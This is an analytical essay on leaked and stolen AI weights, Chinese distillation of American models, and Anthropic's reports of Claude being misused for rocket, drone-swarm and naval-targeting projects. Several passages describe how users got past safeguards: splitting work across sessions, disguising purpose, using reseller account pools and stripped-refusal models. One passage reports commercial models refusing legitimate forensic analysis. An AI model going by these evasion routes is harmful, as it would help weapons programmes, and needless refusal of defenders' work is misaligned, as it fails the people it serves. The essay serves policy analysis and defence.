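Within a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software for running LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. It stored each weight in about half a byte instead of two bytes, which shrank the smallest model from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5, with some loss of quality. Hobbyists soon ran that model on a phone, though slowly.

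On 13 March, researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model and spent less than $600. The team held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary published at the time, points out the irony that careful researchers would respect Meta's rules while bad actors used the leaked files. Within days, some other programmers had made their own Alpaca from the leaked base model and Stanford's published examples.

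LLaMA cost Meta millions of dollars to train, but a small team could change its behaviour for the price of a cheap laptop. For an armed group, that low price matters more than the leak. Any group with one competent programmer could have afforded the computing. However, Alpaca, a model made this way, was only a chatbot and a poor source of facts.

The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". AI-written spam did become common, but nobody appears to have traced a large share of it to LLaMA, and commercial chatbots could write it too. *Runaway LLaMA* argued, by contrast, that earlier open models had done far more good than harm and that wider access would continue the pattern. Those earlier models were much weaker than today's, so their record is poor evidence of the effects of current ones.

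In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 under a more open release policy, which made the model free for most commercial uses. This was within five months of the LLaMA leak, which had seemed to threaten Meta's release policy.

### ChatBIT

In November 2024 Reuters reported on a June 2024 paper by six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of which belong to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. The researchers had fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion weights to create ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence and answering military questions. They hoped it could later help with strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions.

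The researchers did not need the leak, because Llama 2, a better model that was openly published, had been available for almost a year when their paper appeared. Both LLaMA and Llama 2 came in a 13-billion-weight size, and it is unclear from public accounts which one the researchers used. At most, the leak let them start a few months earlier.

ChatBIT was probably not very capable. According to the paper, it outperformed some models that were roughly 90 percent as good as OpenAI's GPT-4, but the researchers did not explain how they measured this. They had fine-tuned it on about 100,000 military dialogues. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president at Meta, called that a drop in the ocean and questioned what it could have achieved. Meta had an interest in playing the project down, and Alpaca had shown that a small set of good examples can teach a model the style and vocabulary of a job. But such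 a set cannot turn a 13-billion-weight model from 2023 into a reliable adviser to a commander. The researchers did not say whether the army had put ChatBIT into service.

Meta's terms forbade military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them against the Chinese army. Days after the report, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. China's armed forces now have even less reason to depend on Meta, since they can use Chinese open-weight models.

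ChatBIT is good evidence that a military will use public weights when they are convenient. It does little to show that publishing Llama gave China an important military advantage, because the researchers themselves supplied the dialogues, which were the part an outsider could not download.

### The record of leaks and thefts

At least one other company has confirmed a leak of weights it had not released. In January 2024 a language model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old Mistral model. Like LLaMA, the model leaked through someone whose organisation had permission to use it.

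The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public thefts of model weights as of December 2025, though a breach at NovelAI, a small company that sells AI writing and image tools, may be an exception. In October 2022 intruders broke into the company's code repositories, and the weights of its image generator then circulated by torrent. The company's statement mentioned stolen software and source code, so whether this counts as a confirmed theft of weights depends on how strictly one reads "confirmed".

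The record became less reassuring in October 2026, when Fireworks AI, which runs and fine-tunes models for more than 10,000 customers, disclosed two break-ins. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights.

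| Date | Model | How the weights got out | What the company said |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | NovelAI's image generator | Intruders broke into code repositories | Confirmed the break-in and the loss of source code |
| March 2023 | LLaMA | Someone put a copy from the research programme on 4chan | Did not deny the leak |
| January 2024 | Miqu, an old Mistral model | A customer's employee posted it | Confirmed the leak |
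| October 2026 | Unfinished models belonging to Fireworks customers | Intruders used stolen credentials and a cloud provider's machines | Confirmed that the breach affected "incomplete models" |

In the first Fireworks break-in, intruders used the company's internal credentials. In the second, they went through an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Accounts differ on which break-in exposed the models. Fireworks linked the first to a criminal group that wanted money, and 杨 says that such groups steal access to AI services to resell it, so the weights may have been a by-product. Nobody has said publicly that the intruders took a complete, working model, or that any of the models was military.

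Even so, the case matters to defence suppliers because the customers lost control of their files through a company they had hired, and partly through one of that company's own contractors. If the files had included a Pentagon model, Section 1513 might not have covered the cloud provider.

Unauthorised access to a closed model is a different problem from a leak of its weights. *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating* (Hart, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a small group of unauthorised users had been using Claude Mythos, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for public release. They were not reported to have obtained the weights, and Anthropic could cut off their access.

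The shortage of public cases is weak evidence that thefts are rare, partly because of how these cases came to light. LLaMA, Miqu and NovelAI's model became known because someone posted them publicly. A spy agency that stole a frontier model would keep the theft secret. Fireworks had to contact its customers because their data was involved, but a company that loses only its own weights may not have to tell anyone. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, lists the theft of a frontier model's weights as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury, and exempts the reports from the state's public records law.

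Suppose thieves had secretly copied weights from five companies, and each theft had a one-in-five chance of becoming public. The chance that outsiders would have heard of none of them is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. The real numbers are unknown, but even after several thefts, there would often be no public record of any.

### What stolen weights would add to public ones

The lead that a stolen general-purpose model would give is shrinking, at least in hacking. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, measured models' hacking ability in July 2026. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

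If a thief needed two months to get a stolen frontier model working, the model would stay ahead of public models for another two to five months. That is long enough for a state to find flaws in an enemy's software, but too short for an armed group that has to recruit engineers first. The lead would be longer if the developer had not yet released the model.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) sets out the limits of AISI's figures. The 2025 range comes from internal tests without a public breakdown by model, and the evidence on long hacking tasks covers only a few simulated networks. The gap may also differ in other fields, and nobody has published a similar figure for military planning.

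An attacker has little financial reason to prefer stolen weights. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures are based on advertised prices for using the models and exclude the cost of the skilled people an attacker needs.

The largest open-weight models are also hard to run privately. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. Few militias could buy and house that many. Renting 64 at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost $192 an hour, but the cloud company would have the group's payment details and might notice what it was doing. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory,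 which a good home computer has. A stolen frontier model would be hard to run privately for the same reasons as Kimi K3, so the small public model is more useful to most groups.

The supplier of a closed model can watch for misuse and close a customer's account, but it cannot monitor a stolen copy or cut off access to it. An open-weight model running on a group's own computer offers the same freedom from the supplier, so a group that mainly wants privacy has no need to steal a model.

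The comparison is different for narrow military models. Public vision models can already recognise cars, trucks and people in clear daylight pictures, because their training data contained many of them. They are likely to do worse with an armoured vehicle under a camouflage net, seen from above through a cheap infrared camera. A stolen military model could add that ability, along with unpublished results from battlefield testing. It would be most useful to an insurgent force fighting an army that hides its vehicles, and least useful to a terrorist cell that attacks unprotected civilians.

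### Whom does withholding delay?

On whether developers should publish weights at all, Commey's paper argues that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get one as good. Commey divides them into sophisticated adversaries such as states and organised criminals, opportunistic attackers with few resources, and defenders such as software maintainers.

In the model, each actor finds a substitute at a random time, at an average rate of λ per year. The chance that an actor still has nothing comparable after t years is e^(−λt), which is also the share of the model's usefulness that publication would add for that actor by then. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After one year, 39 percent of the adversaries and 50 percent of the defenders would still lack a substitute, so withholding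 would have held back defenders more than the adversaries it was aimed at. Opportunistic attackers have a rate close to zero, so nearly all of them would still lack one.

Commey does not say where armed groups belong. A group with a capable state sponsor is closer to the sophisticated adversaries, but most others are closer to the opportunists, whom withholding delays most. That delay is a good reason to hold back a dangerous model, but only while nobody else publishes an equivalent. On AISI's figures, a laboratory that withholds a model with strong hacking skills can expect an open-weight rival in four to seven months. The delay for a particular group could be longer, because the group also has to find hardware and learn to use the model.

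Defenders sometimes need open weights. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff wanted AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own servers, which also kept the evidence inside the company. An American defence contractor might not be able to do the same in its Pentagon work, because Section 1532 restricts the use of Chinese models such as GLM-5.2.

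Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent of them, giving selected defenders a head start in 31.3 percent, keeping the model closed in 18.3 percent, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. These shares are not probabilities, because Commey chose the ranges for illustration, and wider ranges raised the share for closed models to 32.3 percent. Keeping the model closed did much better when opportunistic misuse was severe. It came out best in 38.2 percent of cases in the top quarter of the misuse range, compared with 2.5 percent in the bottom quarter.

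A military targeting model should fall at the severe end. Publishing it would barely help hospitals and software maintainers defend themselves, but it would save an armed group months of work. The case for openness that Commey describes applies to general-purpose models with many peaceful users, and a defence ministry should not use it to justify releasing its drone software.

Commey also argues that safeguards are worth having even if experts can remove them, because they deter casual users. That is partly right, but one expert can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result. Versions of popular models with their refusals removed are already easy to find, so an armed group may not need its own expert.

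### What armed groups have done with open models

The clearest documented use of AI by armed groups is propaganda. In 2024 supporters of the Islamic State group circulated news-style videos with AI-generated presenters, starting days after its attack on a Moscow concert hall. Public reporting did not establish whether they used open-weight or commercial software. Criminals offer a clearer example of the misuse of public weights. The seller of WormGPT, a chatbot for cybercriminals released in 2023, claimed to have built it on the open-weight model GPT-J.

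As of December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of an armed group using an open-weight model to guide its weapons, so this use remains a forecast. The lack of confirmed cases is stronger evidence that this has not happened than it would be for theft, because drones leave wreckage that investigators can examine. However, investigators may not always look for a model or find the memory intact.

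*AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (Fishman, 2026) makes the best-argued forecast, which is that terrorists will attack with simple AI-guided weapons within a few years. Brian Fishman used to run Facebook's work against terrorist groups and co-founded Cinder, which sells safety tools to AI companies, an interest he discloses. He argues that states hesitate to use unreliable autonomous weapons because a miss wastes an expensive system and hitting the wrong people has political and moral consequences. Terrorists who attack soft targets with cheap munitions have less to lose from either mistake. A public vision model that can tell vehicles apart by size would be too crude for the front in Ukraine, where soldiers use concealment and countermeasures, but might be good enough in a city.

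He is probably right that precision will not be the main obstacle for a group willing to kill civilians, but such a group has little need of the model. On-board guidance mainly helps against jamming, and most civilian places have no jammers. A person watching the drone's camera can choose a target better than a crude model can. AI would still help a group that wanted to launch several drones with one operator or attack from beyond radio range. It would also become more attractive if cities installed jammers, as Fishman recommends for likely targets.

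His argument also fits some armed groups better than others. An insurgent army that wants foreign recognition or depends on local people harms its own cause when it kills the wrong people. A group with only a few drones also needs most of them to hit their targets.

Past experience suggests a delay before any wider use. Fishman recalls that in 2007 he and his colleagues wondered why al-Qaeda was ignoring social media, and that three years later the group had begun adopting it. He wants companies that host open models to watch for abuse, and wants Congress to state that fine-tuning a model for a designated terrorist organisation is material support for terrorism. Hosts could catch a group that experiments on rented servers, but they could not monitor a model on the group's own computer.

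### Taking dangerous knowledge out before release

A developer that intends to publish weights can try to leave some abilities out of them. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent.

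The removal therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. It raised the model's failure rate on the test from 9.5 percent to 19 percent, which might stop some attacks, but the published model was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. Much of that skill probably comes from general ability in programming and reasoning, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining the product. Raschka (2026) notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the weights became public on 4 November and that by 3 December the model led the open-weight field on one independent index.

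Filtering has an important advantage over training a model to refuse, because fine-tuning can undo a refusal cheaply, but someone who wants missing knowledge back has to supply it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material about biological threats out of the training data for fairly small language models. The models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material, though they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. Hacking material is easy to find online, so a capable criminal group could assemble a training set for Kimi, but a militia without machine-learning engineers would find this harder.

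The method offers little protection against AI-guided drones. A developer can leave attack instructions out of a language model's training data, but a vision model for ordinary cars has to recognise vehicles and pedestrians, and a drone can use the same ability to find them.

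## Copying and misuse of American models through ordinary accounts

A developer that keeps its weights secret still sends customers the model's answers, which are valuable in themselves. In 2026 American companies and agencies accused Chinese AI firms of training rival models on millions of these answers. Anthropic also found people using Claude to write software for rockets and drones. All of them could reach the models through accounts, without breaking into the servers that held the weights.

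### How distillation works

Distillation trains a weaker model, called the student, on the answers of a stronger one, called the teacher. A developer writes or generates many questions that call for the skill it wants the student to learn, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It throws out the bad answers, often using another model as the judge, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. The training goes through each answer one word, or part of a word, at a time. If the student gave the teacher's next word a 5 percent chance, the training adjusts the student's weights to raise that figure. After enough examples, the student answers new questions much as the teacher would. Stanford's Alpaca was a small, early case of distillation.

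Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, training a "student" model on the output of a "teacher". They can train the student on the probability the teacher gave each possible next word, whereas an outsider usually sees only the finished text. Outsiders therefore try to get the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, which teaches the student a method as well as an answer. Developers of closed models hide or summarise this reasoning, so distillers look for ways to make the model write it out.

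The student does not receive the teacher's weights, and it may learn little about skills that the saved answers don't use. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, told Reuters that distillation means "transferring selected capabilities into a cheaper, locally controlled system". But Anthropic found in experiments that a student could also gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities from answers that barely mentioned those subjects, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything.

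Safeguards transfer less well, because a student is unlikely to learn the teacher's refusals if the distiller leaves them out of the training set.

RAND's limits on outgoing data would do little to prevent distillation. Even 16 million answers of 500 words each would fit within the amount of data that SL4 allows out in a year for a 1-terabyte model.

### Anthropic's figures

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gave totals for five of them.

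| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
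| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total given | |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. Distillation may not have grown that much, since Anthropic had also improved its detection. Some of the exchanges had other purposes too. Alibaba used Claude to help build its research systems, and Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude.

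Some of those customers had military connections. One, who was probably linked to the Chinese army according to Anthropic, thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model to analyse surveillance footage of a single person. Another was working with data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry, and exposed live login details for a government database. Both sent sensitive material to an American company without knowing it. A military that uses a commercial service needs to know which company's model is processing its data.

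Anthropic attributed the February campaigns by comparing internet addresses, technical details attached to the requests and the infrastructure behind the accounts. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. This is good evidence of who was behind the accounts. But only Anthropic holds the full logs, and it has an interest in the outcome as a competitor and as a supporter of limits on chip exports to China.

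### The official warning and the replies

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese firms (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of others. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies traced the distillation back to at least late 2024 and listed versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets. The agencies said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable public models.

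The advisory covers four American developers, so it goes beyond what Anthropic could see by itself. It is not fully independent confirmation, though, because one of its details, that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, had already appeared in Anthropic's February account. The agencies also wrote that the firms acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that this was an inference and that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the government had directed the firms.

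China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as baseless in fact and law in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a normal practice that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and accused Washington of protecting a monopoly. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to the Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. Moonshot had already denied building Kimi K3 by distillation in July, and credited its own innovations.

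The ministry is right that the technique is common. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American developers also face lawsuits for training models on other people's copyrighted work. That makes their complaint less sympathetic. But the ministry's reply does not address the claims about false identities and stolen payment cards, and a company can reasonably object to such conduct even if it distils models itself.

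Distillation is mainly a problem between states and large companies. An armed group would need machine-learning engineers and a lot of computing power to train a useful student model, and no group appears to have publicly been caught trying. A group is more likely to benefit from a student model that somebody else publishes. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, so if the agencies are right, anyone with enough hardware can run a model trained partly on Fable 5's outputs.

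### Chinese military researchers and American answers

The evidence of a link to military systems comes from the researchers' own papers. In July 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) described a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, had compiled many of them. Reuters checked the papers and found about two dozen more military-linked cases.

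The clearest example came from Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. Its researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, so they used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write summaries of software code, then trained a Chinese model on them so that it could run entirely inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training examples for a model that monitors social media.

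Neither project required a frontier model, since GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and Claude 3 Haiku from early 2024. An old, cheap model can be enough for a narrow military task, so a developer that protects only its newest model leaves other useful ones exposed.

Other papers in the review are weaker evidence of copying. Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so it could run on a drone and support targeting without a radio link. The Academy of Military Sciences did similar work for simulated operations at sea. Reuters does not identify the original model in either project as American, and any army might use the same method to fit its own model onto a small computer.

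Papers are also weak evidence of what the Chinese army has in service, because academics everywhere publish prototypes that nobody adopts. The researchers had no obvious reason, however, to invent their use of American models. China's foreign ministry, the Chinese army and OpenAI did not respond to Reuters. Anthropic said it does not offer Claude commercially in China and monitors for violations.

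The Chinese army is also worried about distillation, and in January 2026 researchers at its Army Engineering University published a paper on how to stop outsiders from reconstructing a model's abilities from its outputs. Distillation could also be used on captured weapons. An engineer who can show pictures to a working drone computer and record its responses could, in principle, train a copy of the recognition model without decrypting the original.

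### Claude in weapons projects

Having a closed model do the work is more direct than copying it. Anthropic's September report covers misuse it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including six cases connected with conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. A seventh case, which Anthropic lists under surveillance, involved Iranian targeting of the US Navy. None of the seven cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

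The Yemen case matters most for judging the risk from armed groups. Anthropic describes the users as a cell in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket and two missile programmes. They used Claude instead of software engineers to write and test the programs that steer a weapon in flight. They ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the first one's work.

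Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests. The users got others through by hiding what the software was for and dividing the work between sessions, so that no single conversation revealed the whole project. They test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever had a working weapon. It banned the accounts and passed information to government and private partners.

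Anthropic does not name the organisation behind the cell or say how confident it is about who the users were, but they were probably part of the Houthi movement or working with its permission. The Houthis control most of northern Yemen and already have a missile force, and a team could hardly fire rockets there without their knowledge.

In the Iranian case, a user had Claude help write software to collect and organise public information about American naval forces, including ships' movements, their crews and known weaknesses in their equipment. The user also used Claude to turn this material into handbooks with recommended targets. Anthropic calls the user "Iran-nexus" and names no agency. The same user wrote software for Iranian state systems, including part of a domestic surveillance platform, so was probably a state employee or contractor. Anthropic banned the account and shared its findings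 with government authorities. It does not report that anyone used the handbooks in an attack.

In the Russian case, a small team wanted to build a swarm of attack drones. From mid-May 2026, its members used Claude to write and test much of the software, including the parts that coordinated the drones. The design let the drones choose targets, including people, and attack without human approval. The team trained its own recognition model on combat footage from Ukraine found online. It tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that any drone flew.

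Anthropic thinks the team were probably freelancers with ties to a regional university who did both civilian and military work. They said they were funded by Russian state bodies, including the defence ministry, but Anthropic could not verify this. It linked nine accounts to the group, eight of which were used only for ordinary freelance jobs, and banned those associated with the team.

Anthropic says its own investigators found the activity in all three cases, but it does not explain what first drew their attention, presumably because that information would help others avoid detection.

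### Armed groups, states and private users

| User | Evidence about who they were | Most likely type |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket and missile team in Yemen | Location and the nature of the work; no organisation named | Armed group, or a team with its permission |
| Author of the naval targeting handbooks | Also wrote software for Iranian state systems | State employee or contractor |
| Russian drone-swarm team | Mixed freelance work; unverified claims of state funding | Private, hoping for or already doing state work |
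| Author of Chinese software for jamming and attacking air defences | Links to research institutions, including the Academy of Military Sciences | State researcher |
| Author of a Chinese anti-torpedo proposal | Wrote documents for a navy purchase | Defence company or its contractor |
| Buyer of mixed civilian and military goods in Russia | Called himself or herself a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau | Supplier to the state |
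| Editor of Chinese briefings on energy weapons | Wrote for senior party, military or security officials | Probably worked for the state |

Only one of the seven cases probably involved an armed group, and that group governs territory and has Iran's support. The cases don't reliably show who misuses Claude, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones and can only count the users it catches. A small cell asking a few questions about a commercial drone would be easier to miss and less notable.

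Claude mainly contributed skilled labour. According to Anthropic, the users in the weapons-building cases already had expertise and access to hardware. Kwik assumed in 2022 that armed groups would be unable to program autonomous weapons, and the Yemen case is a reason to doubt that this will remain true. However, the cell was using an AI model to help write guidance software, which is different from putting an AI model in the weapon. The failed test also shows that building a rocket takes more than working code.

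The models are improving at such work. Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said they would have been worse at improving drone or missile software a year earlier, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that, on some military and intelligence tasks, models could do work that previously required scarce, highly trained experts.

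Claude also helped a state steal drone software. Anthropic reports that a Russian espionage group, which it connects to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, used Claude to run much of its hacking. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also stole a complete software development kit for a drone vision system and spent several days taking it apart. Anthropic does not say whether the kit contained trained weights, but this is one of the few public cases of someone stealing a drone vision system's software over a network.

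### How a company controls its accounts

A company that hosts its own model can check customers before it serves them. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, Russia or Iran. When it sees signs that an account is operating from such a country or reselling access, it can demand proof of identity, and it bans accounts that do not provide that proof.

Once a customer is using the model, the company can limit the number of requests and run classifiers, automatic filters for forbidden subjects. Anthropic recently added classifiers for powerful explosives and weapons development. It also shows summaries of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes saved answers less useful for training another model.

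Limits on single accounts do not stop a distiller who has thousands of them. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent Claude almost 300,000 of its customers' requests through a network of 5,380 accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account made fewer than six requests a day, about what an ordinary user might send. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told the Associated Press (2026) that separating illicit distillation from legitimate traffic would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". The model's developer has to compare accounts and look for shared payment details, coordinated timing or thousands of near-identical questions. It can then ban the whole network.

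A weapons team is harder to find by these methods because it may need only a few accounts, so the company has to connect one user's requests over weeks. In another Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests for hacking tools, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. Some business customers also have contracts under which the company keeps no record of their conversations, which protects trade secrets but leaves investigators with few requests to connect.

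Companies can warn each other about misuse. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a political influence campaign in Kenya, and Anthropic told other developers about users whose weapons-related activity spanned several platforms. The September advisory called for more such sharing, but SecureWorld notes that the advisory did not say who would organise it or what legal protection the companies would have.

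The agencies also recommended quietly giving suspected distillers worse answers, since distillers who are openly banned know to switch accounts. This could work well against a distiller, who might train on thousands of poor examples before noticing. But a company that wrongly suspected a hospital or an arms-control researcher would give them bad answers without telling them. Companies should reserve the method for networks they have already attributed with high confidence.

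### What a ban can stop

The great advantage of these controls over protecting weights is that the company can withdraw access. When Anthropic found the Yemen team, it could stop Claude from writing any more of their software. It could also see what they were doing, while governments and United Nations investigators have usually had to piece together such programmes from wreckage. Nobody could have done either if the team had been running stolen or published weights on its own computers.

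Banning an account does not recover what the model has already produced. The Yemen team had built a simulation toolkit that works offline, without Claude. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to write a mass-surveillance system for the state intelligence service, which can keep running it with a local model even though Anthropic has closed the account. People who train their own models on an American model's answers also keep the answers they have saved.

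Banned users also come back. After Anthropic shut down a platform that resold Claude to biologists in countries Anthropic does not serve, the operator regained access within days. When Anthropic banned one set of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, Alibaba moved its requests to another set. Resellers make this easy by selling access through large pools of false accounts, and one managed more than 20,000 at once. Lawfare reports that intermediaries forge identity documents, and that some travel to low-income countries to recruit real people to complete identity checks in person. Criminals also steal access keys from legitimate customers, and one used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

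Better identity checks would still make misuse riskier for an armed group. The group could probably buy access from a reseller, but the reseller may record everything the group types, including its plans, and sell the transcripts, as some already do. However, honest users who lack official papers or have good reason to stay anonymous could lose access. Strict checks therefore make more sense for the most dangerous abilities than for every chatbot account.

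The company also decides what counts as misuse. WDBO quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who worries about companies making such judgements "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight". His objection is reasonable where the law is unclear, as it often is with surveillance software, but much weaker for a missile programme in Yemen, which few governments would want an American company to assist.

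Banned users can switch to another model, which is the hardest weakness to fix. The biology platform automatically sent a more permissive competitor the questions that Claude would refuse. The Chinese researcher who wrote the air-defence software was already running another model on an internal network while using Claude. A team in Yemen could also download an open-weight model, though probably a less capable one.

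A ban also stops the company from observing the project. A government might sometimes prefer to watch a weapons team longer, to learn who its members are and where they get their parts. But the company could not let the work continue, since every useful answer might bring the rocket closer to flying. It could warn the government before closing the accounts and keep the records for investigators, which would preserve some of the intelligence without giving the team more help.
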